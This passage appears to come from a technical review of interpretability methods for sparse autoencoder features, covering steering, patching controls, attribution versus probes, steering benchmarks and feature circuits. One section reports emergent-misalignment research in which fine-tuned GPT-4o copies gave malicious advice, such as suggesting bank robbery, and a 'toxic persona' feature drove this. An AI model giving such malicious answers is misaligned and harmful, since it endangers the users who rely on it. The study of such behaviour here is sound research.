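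The choice of which tokens to steer can decide whether an effect appears. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, studied features in Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google chat model, while it played characters such as a janitor or a dog. Steering any of four features at an early layer made the model drop the character and comment on the role as an AI assistant would. Three of them could do so even after the character had replied, but only when the steered tokens included at least part of a later message from the user. Steering only the model's own words would have suggested that these features had no effect at that stage. The choice of layer matters too. Danilov and colleagues left out layer 29 of the model's 34 because steering there had little effect in early trials, since few layers remained after it for the change to affect.

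If steering continues while the model generates text, each steered word becomes part of the input for later words. Steering therefore affects a long answer both directly and through the earlier words it altered.

Edit strength is hard to compare between studies because researchers use different units. Ameisen and colleagues multiply the feature's current activation, while Danilov and colleagues add or subtract twice its peak activation across their dataset. Others use the typical length of the activation vectors at the edited layer. *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, a steering experiment on the open model Llama 3.1 8B, reports that the best strength is about half that length and that the useful range is narrow. Below such a range the edit has no noticeable effect, and above it the text stops making sense.

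### Features that write to several layers

The features of a *cross-layer transcoder* (CLT) need a different procedure. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reproduce the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones, so it has a separate direction for every layer it writes to. Ameisen and colleagues warn that steering a feature by adding each direction at its own layer as the model runs risks counting the effect twice.

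Suppose a feature in layer 1 accounts for 1 unit of the MLP output at layer 2 and 1 unit at layer 3, and that in the original model the layer 3 MLP writes its unit in response to the one from layer 2. Doubling the feature should then add 2 units in total. But if the experimenter adds 1 unit at layer 2 during the run, the layer 3 MLP writes an extra unit in response. When the experimenter also adds the feature's second unit at layer 3, the total added is 3. Over many layers, the excess can grow much larger.

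*Constrained patching* prevents this. The experimenter records the MLP outputs from an unedited run, adds the feature's changes to them for a chosen range of layers, and holds the outputs in that range at the resulting values. In the example, the MLPs at layers 2 and 3 each write exactly 1 unit more, because the layer 3 MLP cannot respond to the edit. Layers after the range run normally and do respond. Ameisen and colleagues also hold attention patterns at their unedited values, so their results leave out any effect the edit would have by changing those patterns.

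The drawback is that the experimenter has to choose where the range ends. No single range gives the feature's entire effect, because a short range misses some of what the feature writes and a long one blocks the reactions the experimenter wants to observe. In the "DAG" example, features active on the word "Analytics" act mostly through other features at layer 13 and beyond. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expect the effect of editing them to level off before layer 13 and to shrink as the range extends further. They also describe *iterative patching*, which recalculates the features inside the range so that they can react to the edit, but repeatedly encoding and decoding the state can cause errors to build up.

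### Steering a persona up and down

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) provides some of the strongest evidence that single features causally influence a model's behavior. Betley and colleagues discovered *emergent misalignment* when they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang and colleagues showed that training on bad advice has the same effect. They trained copies of GPT-4o on 6,000 questions with incorrect answers in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When they asked a copy trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank.

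Each model answered 44 questions, and another model judged the answers. The *misalignment score* is the percentage of answers that show malicious intent or promote illegal or unethical acts. The original GPT-4o scored 0%. Copies trained on bad advice about maths, science, health or cars scored between 56% and 71%, and a copy trained on insecure code scored 20%.

The researchers then trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of the base model, the version of GPT-4o before chat training. They selected the 1,000 features whose average activation on the 44 questions had risen most after training on bad data. They added each feature's direction to the original GPT-4o's activations at every token, with a strength of 0.4 times the typical length of an activation vector. They retested the 40 most effective features at strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and, for each, used the highest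 strength at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. They also steered the misaligned copies in the opposite direction, with the same limit on incoherence.

The strongest feature, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, raised GPT-4o's misalignment score from 0% to 57%. It is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. The next two features, both related to sarcasm, raised the score to 43% and 38%, and the ninth and tenth raised it to 6%. Steering the misaligned copies away from the toxic persona reduced their misalignment. According to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), this steering almost completely suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code, but was less effective on the misalignment caused by bad legal advice.

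In another experiment, steering the original model towards the toxic persona made it better at predicting the answers in every incorrect-advice dataset and worse at predicting those in almost every correct-advice dataset. Training rewards better prediction, so training on incorrect advice could favour a higher activation of this feature.

Steering did not reproduce all the effects of training, however. GPT-4o steered with the toxic persona feature recommended illegal acts in 54% of the relevant tests but gave factually incorrect answers in 0%, compared with 61–92% for the bad-advice copies. Steering with a sarcasm feature caused factual errors in 22% of tests, but no single feature matched the full pattern of any trained copy. Some misaligned answers also seem to have a source other than the toxic persona feature. Models trained on certain human-written datasets occasionally gave malicious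 answers, often alongside incoherent ones, with little activation of that feature.

A follow-up in December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the features whose activation had fallen most. Steering the misaligned copies towards one of these, the "assistant persona" feature, brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all of them. But pushing down many of the best of these features in the original GPT-4o did little to make it misaligned. OpenAI interprets the toxic persona as an active driver of misalignment and the helpful features as protection against it. It is worth steering in both directions, because an experimenter who only pushed the helpful features down would have concluded that most of them hardly matter for misalignment.

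The 57% is a total effect. Adding this direction at every token of GPT-4o's middle layer, at the chosen strength, makes the model give malicious answers to many of these 44 questions. This doesn't show which later components carry the effect, or what would happen at another layer or on other questions. It also doesn't show how the unedited GPT-4o works, since that model gives no malicious answers. The downward result is more informative about the misaligned copies, because the feature's activation had risen in them. But that edit subtracts a fixed amount chosen for its effect, which could push the state well below where it was before the bad training.

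### Controls

Several controls can rule out simpler explanations of such results. The easiest to run is a *null edit*, which encodes and decodes the state but leaves every activation unchanged. If the experimenter keeps the error term, the output should match the original exactly. Any difference suggests that there is a bug or that the reconstruction error was lost.

Experimenters can also compare the feature with random directions, using edits of equal size, to check whether any edit that large would have the same effect. This test may be too easy, because a random direction can fall where the model is relatively inactive, as Ameisen and colleagues note. Comparing the feature with others from the same dictionary is a harder test. Dupre la Tour and Mossing plot the effects of their chosen features against the typical range for random features, and many fall outside it. In an informal version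 of this control, the tenth-best of the persona study's 1,000 candidates raised misalignment to only 6%, so strong steering does not by itself make GPT-4o malicious.

Another worry is that an edit's effect appears only at activations the model never reaches. Setting the feature to a naturally occurring value addresses this. Activation patching, for example, takes the value from another prompt. For the misaligned copies of GPT-4o, researchers could use the toxic persona feature's average activation before the training that made them misaligned. If restoring that value removed the misalignment, it would be stronger evidence that the copies rely on the feature than if a large negative push removed it.

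Testing an edit at several strengths shows whether its effect grows steadily and whether it appears before the text becomes incoherent. Wang and colleagues found that misalignment rose with strength while incoherence stayed within their 10% limit. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) applies the same limit to open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The strengths have to differ between families because their SAE directions differ in length.

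Off-target measurements test whether an edit changes only the intended behaviour. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that amplifying refusal features in a chat model made it more resistant to jailbreaks but lowered its scores on several benchmarks, even for safe inputs. Dupre la Tour and Mossing found that the same feature was the strongest at causing both misaligned answers and undue agreement with a user's beliefs. It raised the first by 53% and the second by 40%. Steering with it made the text provocative and extreme in general, so a researcher who had measured only misalignment could easily have given the feature too narrow a name.

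*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, November 2024) was an early proposal for standard measures. Its *intervention success rate* is how often the output shows the intended change, such as mentioning coffee after a coffee feature is increased. The *coherence-intervention tradeoff* plots this rate against a language model's rating of the text for grammar, consistency and relevance to the prompt. On 210 open-ended prompts and ten simple topics, success rose with the size of the edit and then levelled off, while very strong edits produced repetitive text. One SAE edit for yoga produced a story about a yoga class in a tree, and a stronger one made the model repeat the words "a sequence that is".

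Asking the model to talk about the topic gave a better tradeoff than any of the internal edits. SAEs also needed larger edits than methods that work directly with the model's output vocabulary. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to inaccurate feature labels, noting that one "coffee" feature sometimes responded to beans. But they also passed on the SAE's reconstruction without the error term, so their measure of edit size was above zero for SAEs even before they changed a feature. Reconstruction error may therefore account for some of the SAEs' apparent disadvantage.

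## Why an active feature may have no effect

Researchers usually find features by running a model on many prompts, recording each feature's activation, and ranking the features by how closely their activations track some behaviour. Then they ablate or steer the top-ranked features, as if a feature that accompanies a behaviour must also influence it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, an October 2026 paper by Guo, Li and Chen, shows how far this assumption can fail and proposes ranking features by a different quantity.

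In the paper's main illustration, Gemma-2-9B assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". FDFI, a statistical method that scores features by how much their activations help predict the output, selected 39 features for this task. Zeroing the 23rd-ranked feature raised the probability to 0.403. Zeroing the top-ranked feature raised it only to 0.353, although that edit changed the model's state four times as much. A calculation from the gradient approximately predicted both results before anyone ran the edits.

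Guo, Li and Chen chose this example after seeing their main results, and their rule for choosing it required gradient-based selection to have done better. The example therefore illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is. The effect was also much smaller in other examples. Zeroing the 23rd-ranked feature raised the probability of "Arabic" for Lebanon by 0.014 and of "Italian" for Italy by 0.007.

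### Attribution as an estimand

The gradient calculation estimates the effect of one specified edit. Let H be the model's activations on a prompt at the layer of interest, F(H) the output being studied, and Δ(H) the change that the edit makes to H. The *attribution* of the edit is

α = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)]

The gradient ∇F(H) gives how fast the output changes with each number in H. For a single prompt, the attribution is the slope-times-change estimate from the toy network, summed over all the numbers in H. If an edit lowers one number by 2 and leaves another unchanged, and their slopes are 0.3 and 5, the estimate is 0.3 × (−2) + 5 × 0 = −0.6. The E is the average over prompts. One backward pass through the model gives all the slopes for a prompt, so researchers also use such estimates to search for circuits among thousands of features.

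A feature's attribution is specific to an edit, so the same feature has one attribution for steering at the last token and another for ablation at every token. Attribution is also averaged over prompts, so a feature that raises the output on half of the prompts and lowers it equally on the other half gets an attribution of zero, even though it affects the output on every prompt.

### What activations leave undetermined

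The smallest example in the paper by Guo, Li and Chen has an activation of two numbers that are always equal, H = (X, X), and an output equal to the second number. A researcher fits a *linear probe*, a regression that predicts the output from some reading of the activations. The output goes up by 1 whenever the first number does, so a probe that reads the first number predicts that adding 1 to it will raise the output by 1. The true effect is 0, because the output depends only on the second number.

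This is another case of the identifiability problem. A model whose output was the first number would have produced the same activations and outputs, and in that model the prediction would be correct. No probe, correlation, rank test or difference between averages can distinguish the two models, because these methods use only the activations and outputs, which are the same in both.

Guo, Li and Chen prove this in general. Activations vary in only some directions across ordinary prompts, so these prompts show how the output changes in those directions and no others. If the average edit moves the activations even partly in another direction, scores based on those prompts cannot determine the size or sign of the edit's first-order effect. The proof assumes that one cannot rule out in advance a model whose output has some additional slope in that other direction. Anyone with access to the weights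 can find the first-order effect by computing the gradient.

In the experiments, more than 99.9% of the length of a typical steering edit lay outside the directions that the observed prompts covered. This figure is so high partly because the experiments compared prompts in groups of at most eleven, and eleven points can differ along at most ten directions in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A larger sample might cover more of the edit, but the proof would still apply unless the sample covered all of the edit.

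### Three sources of the gap

To compare a probe with an attribution, we multiply the probe's slope by the average change the edit makes to the probe's input. This product is a prediction of the attribution, and the difference between the two is exactly the sum of three terms.

*Curvature*, which the paper calls the Stein residual, arises because a probe fits one straight line across different prompts, while the gradient measures the slope at each prompt. The *omitted-variable term* is the problem in the (X, X) example, where the number the probe reads moves together with another that the edit doesn't change. In a language model, the other number may belong to a different token. The *edit-gradient covariance* appears when the size of the edit differs between prompts, as in ablation, and is zero for steering by a fixed amount. If a feature is most active on the prompts where the output is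 most sensitive to it, multiplying the average edit by the average slope understates the attribution.

The paper gives a small example of each. The last column below adds the average effect of actually making the edit.

| Source of the gap | Activations | Output | Edit | Probe predicts | Attribution | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature | −1 or 1, equally often | x³ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
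| Omitted variable | (X, X) | Second number | Add 1 to the first number | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Edit-gradient covariance | 0 or 2, equally often | x²/4 | Set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

In the bottom row, the probe happens to be right and the attribution is twice the actual effect. The slope at 2 is 1, so the gradient predicts that lowering the activation by 2 will lower the output by 2. But the slope shrinks as the activation falls, so the output falls only from 1 to 0. The toy network's unit B had a more extreme version of the same problem. Attribution is a better basis than association for predicting what an edit will do, but only making the edit can confirm the prediction.

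### How large the gap is in real models

Guo, Li and Chen studied GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with one SAE on the residual stream at one layer. Their eleven tasks included recalling capitals and birthplaces, giving antonyms, adding numbers, and the Mary and John task. They used 7,063 prompts to select features and 1,755 others for evaluation. They measured the output as the log-probability of the right answer, in units of its standard deviation within the task. They compared only prompts with the same task, answer and length, because a probe fitted to all of a task's prompts mostly picked up differences between answers and lengths.

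The main probe measured the component of the last token's activation vector along the feature's direction. For the features that FDFI selected, the median attribution of a steering edit was 2.8% to 4.6% of the probe's coefficient, depending on the model, so someone relying on the probe would typically expect an effect more than 20 times too large. The gap was larger for features chosen for their large coefficients, which were typically 130 to 400 times the measured effect of a small push.

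Some of this gap could be noise. A coefficient estimated from few prompts is often too large by chance, which would make the ratio look small even if the two quantities were equal. The researchers simulated that case and got typical median ratios of 7–23%. All 20,000 simulated medians for each model were above the observed one, so noise alone does not explain the gap. The evidence is weaker for individual features, since tests established a gap for only 227 of the 756 feature-task combinations.

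The next test was whether each method could predict the direction of an ablation's effect. The gradient got the sign right in 91–97% of cases and the probe in only 17–35%, which is worse than chance. The probe scored so low partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong, and the probe predicts no change whenever the feature is inactive at the last token, the only token it reads. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, about a third of the selected combinations had a noticeable attribution but a probe prediction of zero or almost zero, nearly always because the feature was never active at that token. Probes that averaged over all the prompt's tokens mostly avoided this problem, but they still overstated the attribution, and on average their sign differed from the attribution's for 16–54% of features, depending on the model and the type of average.

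The gradient's accuracy depends on the size of the push. It matched the effect of the smallest pushes almost perfectly, but these typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%, so the match mainly confirms that the calculation was correct. When the push equalled a feature's maximum observed activation, the estimate was off by more than half its own size for 4–24% of the FDFI-selected features. At five times the maximum, it was off by that much for 65–74% of them and for 39–60% of the features with large coefficients. Many steering experiments use pushes in or beyond this range, such as the Golden Gate Bridge clamp, which was ten times the feature's maximum.

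Choosing features by attribution has the same limit. In 28 combinations of a model and a task, the researchers checked whether each ranking put the feature with the strongest steering response first. For pushes of one standard deviation, attribution succeeded in all 28 cases and FDFI in 4, about as many as random choice would. For pushes of one maximum activation, the counts fell to 16 and 3, and for pushes of five maximum activations, to 5 and 2. A ranking by gradient is therefore a poor guide to which feature will work best for heavy steering.

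The ablation results are more encouraging because they come from prompts that were not used to choose the features. In all 28 cases, sets of up to ten features chosen by attribution had larger average effects than sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients. They also had larger average effects than FDFI's sets in 23 cases, but that advantage varied too much across tasks to be statistically reliable. A larger effect is not necessarily more useful, since it may change the answer in a way nobody wanted.

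### Steering benchmarks as a test of selection

The same gap may help explain why SAEs disappointed many people as a tool for controlling models. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, tests whether a method can make a model include a given concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on how well it includes the concept, how well it follows the instruction, and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

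*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives examples of how this scoring works. With a "China" feature turned up, a model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. The answer got 2 for the concept but 0 for the instruction, so it scored 0 overall. With an "alcohol" feature turned up, a model was asked how to say "good evening" in French. It correctly answered "Bonsoir" and then added a warning about excessive drinking, and this answer scored 1.5.

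SAEs did worse than simple baselines on *AxBench*, and much worse than prompting the model to mention the concept. A feature may score low because it has little effect at any usable strength, or because it has a clear effect that its label does not describe. The benchmark took its labels from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features labelled by language models. As with the coffee feature that sometimes responded to beans, a label based on when a feature is active can be a poor guide to what the feature adds to the text.

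Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argued that SAEs steer well if one selects the right features. They distinguish *input features*, which mainly capture patterns in the text that the model reads, from *output features*, which have an understandable effect on the text that it writes. To find the second kind they use an *output score*. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, describe how it works. One first passes the feature's direction through the model's output matrix to see which tokens it promotes most directly. Then one amplifies the feature and measures how far those tokens rise in the model's predictions. The measure of support for the tokens is

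P = (1 − best rank / vocabulary size) × highest probability

and the output score is P with the feature amplified minus P without. Suppose a feature's tokens are "cake" and "dessert" and the vocabulary has 1,000 tokens. If the better of the two is normally in 100th place with probability 0.001, P is 0.0009. If amplifying the feature moves it to first place with probability 0.2, P becomes about 0.2, and so does the score. A feature that is active on every recipe but leaves these tokens where they were would score about zero.

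Wang and Hu's team trained 90 SAEs on three models, using five designs and six sparsity levels, and tested this kind of selection on them. Without selection, the average steering scores for the three models were 0.13, 0.17 and 0.14 out of 2. Selecting by output score raised them to 0.23, 0.29 and 0.26. Selecting by the team's own criterion, the change in the model's confidence in its most likely next token when the feature is amplified, raised them to 0.33, 0.40 and 0.29.

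The paper describes this last step as a 52.52% improvement over the output score. That number is the difference between the new criterion's average gain over no selection, 128%, and the output score's, 75%. Compared directly, the new criterion beats the output score by 13–41%. Some of its gain may also come from the team sorting features into tiers, trying several, and keeping the tier that steered best for each SAE. Even so, both criteria measure a feature's effect on the output, and both improved steering considerably, from a very low starting point.

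### Whether interpretable features steer better

Wang and colleagues built their 90 SAEs mainly to find out whether more interpretable SAEs are also better for steering. They measured interpretability by having a language model describe a feature from examples and then predict which new texts would activate it. The rank correlation between the interpretability score and the steering score was 0.30. For two SAEs picked at random, this means the more interpretable one is also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the scores were unrelated. After selection by the confidence criterion, the correlation fell to 0.08, which is not distinguishable from zero.

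These correlations compare whole SAEs by their average interpretability and steering scores, so they don't show whether a clearly labelled feature steers better than an obscure one from the same SAE. The correlation also varied with sparsity. Before selection, it was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs and slightly negative among some of the densest, though the negative values could be due to chance. The study does show that a good score for predicting activations is weak evidence of good steering, as one would expect if the two scores measure different things.

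Jørgensen and Hansen complicate this account, because they found features that steer well mainly by looking at when the features are active. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each feature, they calculated the share of each post's tokens on which it was active and looked for the tag that this share predicted best. They also discarded features with a low output score. Steering Gemma-2-9B with the resulting features and labels did worse than prompting, but on several of the forums it came close to the benchmark's result for LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights.

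Surprisingly, performance fell only modestly without the output score, the one part of the procedure that measures an effect. The selected features also steered better than random ones when both kept their original Neuronpedia labels, so better labels were not the whole explanation.

The AxBench result is consistent with the proof by Guo, Li and Chen, which shows that activations cannot guarantee an effect but does not establish how often they are a good guide. The two experiments also measure different things. A feature that is active throughout posts about baseball may well make the model more likely to produce words about baseball, which is enough to score well on AxBench. Guo, Li and Chen measured how much a feature changes the log-probability of one correct answer, on prompts that share that answer. Many features could be active on such prompts without affecting the choice of answer.

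There are also reasons to be cautious about the steering result. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned the strength separately for each feature, whereas AxBench used one strength for all features. Their simpler labels also improved prompting. They adjusted their selection thresholds based on steering ratings at one of the two layers they tested, so their procedure did use information about effects there. The method did not steer Llama-3.1-8B well.

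### Features whose effects depend on the context

All these scores assign one number to a feature, which makes sense only if the feature has roughly the same effect in every context. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested this with a method called Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis. They removed the same active feature in up to 64 contexts and recorded how the logits of all tokens changed each time. Each result is a vector with one entry per token in the vocabulary. If the vectors all point in nearly the same direction, the feature has a consistent effect that differs only in strength.

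They expected the answer to depend on the kind of feature. A *value-like* feature represents a fixed piece of information, such as a particular country. A *pointer-like* feature supports an operation on whatever the prompt contains. For example, removing a pointer-like feature that helps the model copy an earlier word should lower the logit of "apple" in one prompt and of "car" in another.

The candidate pointer-like features in Gemma-2-2B were those active on at least 90% of the prompts in tasks such as copying a random word, applying a made-up rule or translating. Only 3 of the 239 selected, counted across four tasks and three SAEs, had effects in one consistent direction. The value-like features came from a test in which swapping part of the model's internal state makes it assign a city to a different country. Consistent directions were also rare among these features, at 5 of 7,715 in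 one SAE, 14 of 1,167 in another and 6 of 1,750 in the third. But 14–36% of them had effects with some simpler structure, usually a spread over a few directions.

The pointer-like features did affect the model's answers. In one task, the prompt assigns labels to groups of words, and the model has to give the right label for a new list. Removing nine selected features together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other features with similar activations left it at 93.6% on average. However, few if any of the nine selected features could serve as a fixed direction for steering.

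Whether such a feature looks consistent therefore depends on which output the experimenter measures. Removing the feature may lower the log-probability of the right answer every time, but it will change the logit of "apple" on only some prompts, so an experimenter who tracks that logit may conclude that the feature is unreliable.

These counts have limitations. Most of the features that qualified for analysis fitted none of the patterns the method recognises, and Hoang and colleagues warn against extending their conclusions to those features. When they measured each feature's effect, they replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and left out the error. Omitting the error can change how later layers respond, though they kept it when they removed whole sets of features. They also only removed features. Amplifying a feature strongly might have a more uniform effect, because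 it can outweigh whatever the context contributes.

### What a good steering score says about mechanism

A high AxBench score shows that adding a feature's direction at some strength makes a model write about a concept while staying reasonably fluent and on task. This is good evidence of control, and it supports a label for what the feature does to the output. Jørgensen and Hansen recommend steering as a check on labels for this reason. But steering doesn't test whether the feature is active on the concept, or on that concept alone, so a successful result can confirm only the output side of a label, although they say it would confirm the "ground truth" label.

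As with the persona features, successful steering shows little about how the unedited model works, especially since most of the test instructions have nothing to do with the concept. When the unedited model writes about baseball, it might use this feature, a different one, or several that each contribute a little. To find out, one would have to remove the feature on prompts where the model writes about baseball and trace which later components change as a result.

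A low score doesn't rule out a role in the mechanism either, because the feature may act through later features that also need other inputs. The nine features in the labelling task show that a model can depend on features that few people would choose for steering. None of the scores in these studies accounts for which later features a feature connects to, although those connections can also help predict what an edit will do.

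Guo, Li and Chen have a similar reservation about attribution, and leave open whether the feature is necessary, sufficient or the only mechanism for a behaviour. In AxBench, prompting outperforms the SAE methods even though a prompt identifies no internal component, so a high score does not by itself show that a method has identified one.

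## Finding circuits made of sparse features

A list of features that affect an output does not show how they work together. Suppose editing shows that two features make "are" more likely after "The teachers". One is active on plural nouns, and the other promotes plural verbs. The noun feature might act by switching on the verb feature, or each might separately raise the probability of "are". Proposing a circuit means choosing between these accounts, because a circuit specifies which features act on which others and through what intermediate steps. Earlier layers can affect later ones but not the reverse, so it is easy to tell which way a connection runs and harder to find which of the possible connections matter.

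Researchers first traced circuits among attention heads and whole layers. Wang and colleagues traced the Mary and John circuit with *path patching*, which replaces the signal one component sends to another and leaves the sender's other effects unchanged. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues automated the search by pruning connections step by step. Others estimated each connection's effect from gradients, or learned by gradient descent which connections to keep. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, which reviews this history, notes that testing connections one at a time takes more computation as the number of components grows. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, whereas the dictionaries that Marks and colleagues trained for Pythia-70M, a smaller model, hold more than 600,000 features, or well over 100 billion possible pairs.

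### Scoring every feature at once

Marks and colleagues begin with pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". They call one the clean prompt and the other the patch prompt. They also choose a measure m of the model's output that should differ between the two prompts, here the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is".

The researchers place SAEs throughout the model. In Pythia-70M, they use one for the token embeddings and, in each of the six layers, one each for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. For Gemma-2-2B, they use 78 public SAEs with 16,384 features each. At every site, they rewrite the activation vector as a sum of features plus the reconstruction error. This leaves the model's output unchanged but lets them edit each feature's activation separately or take gradients with respect to it. Each feature at each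 token position becomes a node in a graph, as does the whole error vector at each site and position, which is called an *error node*.

The score of a node a is its *indirect effect*:

IE(a) = m(clean prompt, with a set to its value on the patch prompt) − m(clean prompt)

This is activation patching applied to one feature. It measures the total effect of the patch and estimates the mediated effect of changing the prompt, which is the part of the change's effect that passes through this feature.

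Running the model again for every node would take far too long, so the method estimates the scores. The faster estimate, attribution patching, uses the slope at the clean prompt and needs only two forward passes and one backward pass to score all nodes. Marks and colleagues compared it with exact effects on 30 prompts and found it generally good, except in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream, where it underestimated them. They therefore used *integrated gradients*, which average the slope over ten points between the clean and patch values.

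Suppose m = ReLU(a − 1), where a is 0 on the clean prompt and 4 on the patch prompt. The true effect of the patch on m is 3. The slope at a = 0 is 0, so an estimate from that slope alone is 0. Averaging the slope over ten evenly spaced points from 0.4 to 4 gives a closer estimate. The slope is 1 at the eight points above the threshold and 0 at the other two, so the average is 0.8 and the estimate is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2.

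However, a more accurate score does not always select a better circuit. The toy network with units A to D is an example, with x = 1 as the clean input and x = 0 as the patch input. Integrated gradients correctly give B a total effect of zero, because the slope is 2 over half of the range and −2 over the other half. B therefore drops out of the circuit, although the unedited network relies on it. The quicker estimate of −2 is wrong as a total effect but keeps B in the circuit.

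The method averages each node's score over all the pairs and keeps the nodes whose average score exceeds a threshold in absolute value. If the prompts share a template, the same feature at two token positions counts as two nodes. For ordinary text, the method first sums a feature's scores over all positions, so the feature counts as one node. If no natural patch prompt exists, the method sets the patch value to zero.

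### What the edges add

So far, the procedure has estimated the effects of a very large number of single-feature edits without running them. The result is a ranked list of features, which becomes a circuit only when edges between them are added. All the reservations about first-order estimates and total effects apply to each entry in the list.

To score an edge from an upstream node u to a downstream node d, Marks and colleagues ask what value d would take if u had its patch value while every node between them kept its clean value. They then set d to that value and let the rest of the model respond. The score is the resulting change in m. The gradient version is a product of three numbers:

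edge score = (slope of m with respect to d) × (direct slope of d with respect to u) × (change in u)

Suppose the plural-noun feature is 4 higher on the patch prompt. Each unit of it raises the verb feature by 0.8 in total, but 0.5 of this passes through a third feature, so the direct slope is 0.3. If each unit of the verb feature raises m by 0.5, the edge score is 0.5 × 0.3 × 4 = 0.6. Using the full slope of 0.8 would give 1.6, which wrongly includes the 1.0 that passes through the third feature.

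Editing the noun feature alone affects all of these routes at once, so it cannot separate them as the edge scores can, at least for small changes around the clean prompt. Because the edge scores are slopes, they would miss the toy network's link from B to D.

### Testing a circuit by removing everything else

To test a circuit C, one can remove the rest of the model and see how much of the behaviour remains. Marks and colleagues set every node outside the circuit to its average over the task's prompts at that token position. Let m(C) be the average of m in this condition, m(M) its average in the full model, and m(∅) its average when all nodes are ablated. The *behavioural faithfulness* of the circuit is

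(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

If the full model scores 3, the fully ablated model 0.5 and the circuit 2, faithfulness is (2 − 0.5) / (3 − 0.5) = 0.6. Subtracting the fully ablated model's score, m(∅), matters because a model with every node set to its average still has information about the task (for example, that a verb should come next), but not about the particular sentence.

*Completeness* is the same calculation for the model with the circuit removed. Despite the name, the ideal value is 0, which means that the rest of the model can't perform the task without the circuit. Both numbers can fall below 0 or above 1, and both can change with the kind of ablation.

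This test would reveal the mistake in the toy example. If x is 0 half the time and 1 the other half, B's average is 0.5 and D's is 0. At x = 1, the full network outputs 2 and the fully ablated network outputs 1. Keeping only A still gives 1 because B stays at its average. Faithfulness is therefore 0. Keeping both A and B gives 2, so faithfulness is 1.

The faithfulness test ablates nodes but leaves all the connections among the remaining nodes in place, including those the researcher left out of the diagram. Two diagrams with the same nodes and completely different edges would therefore get the same score. High faithfulness is evidence that the researcher found the right features, but it doesn't confirm the connections drawn between them.

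### Subject-verb agreement

The main test task was choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. It had four versions: a simple subject ("The parents"), a subject inside a relative clause, a subject separated from its verb by a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers like"), and one separated by a prepositional phrase ("The secretaries near the cars"). For comparison, Marks and colleagues applied the same method to neurons instead of features. They evaluated only the last two thirds of each circuit, because early nodes mostly respond to particular words and the test sentences used different words.

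| Model | Feature circuit: nodes that explain most of the behaviour | Neuron circuit: nodes needed to explain half |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | About 100 | About 1,500 |
| Gemma-2-2B | About 500 | About 50,000 |

The results for completeness differed in a similar way. Ablating a few nodes of a feature circuit destroyed the model's performance, whereas a neuron circuit required ablating hundreds of neurons in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

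The features were also easier to understand than neurons. Marks and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety to rate the interpretability of neurons and features from 0 to 100. Random neurons averaged 33 and random features 53. Among those with the largest effects on subject-verb agreement across a relative clause, neurons averaged 30 and features 62. These raters may see more meaning in neurons and features than other people would.

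For example, a sentence that starts "The girl that the teacher sees" should continue with "has", not "have". In both models, the circuit for such sentences includes features that detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and directly promote matching verbs. These features also act through a longer route, in which other features detect the boundaries of the clause and attention carries the subject's number to the clause's last word. Gemma also has features that stay active through a whole noun phrase and track the number of its main noun. In each model, over 85% of the features in this circuit also appear in the circuit for prepositional phrases, which suggests that the model handles the two constructions in much the same way.

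A list of features could not provide this kind of account. But the account comes from circuits that the researchers deliberately kept small enough to annotate, with 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma, and each has a faithfulness of only 0.21. About four fifths of the effect on these sentences therefore depends on nodes outside the circuits, and those nodes may or may not follow the same two routes. Circuits that explain most of the behaviour are generally larger than any that anyone has read in full.

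The method can also show that one behaviour has more than one source. Marks and colleagues sorted a large text corpus into thousands of groups on which Pythia-70M seemed to do similar things, and computed a circuit for each group automatically. In one group, the model predicts the word "to" before a verb, and the circuit contained two mechanisms. One set of features responds to words that "to" can follow directly, as in "They were excited to", and another responds to an object between the verb and "to", as in "They asked us to". In a group about continuing numbered lists, general features for counting upwards worked with narrower ones that copy a specific number from earlier in the list. Nobody has tested these circuits systematically, and Marks and colleagues call evaluating them an open problem.

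### Removing irrelevant features from a classifier

The paper's practical demonstration, SHIFT, addresses classifiers that have learned a misleading cue because it couldn't be distinguished from the right one in the training data. Marks and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish professors from nurses by their biographies, but all the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the labels perfectly. They then tested the classifiers on a set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

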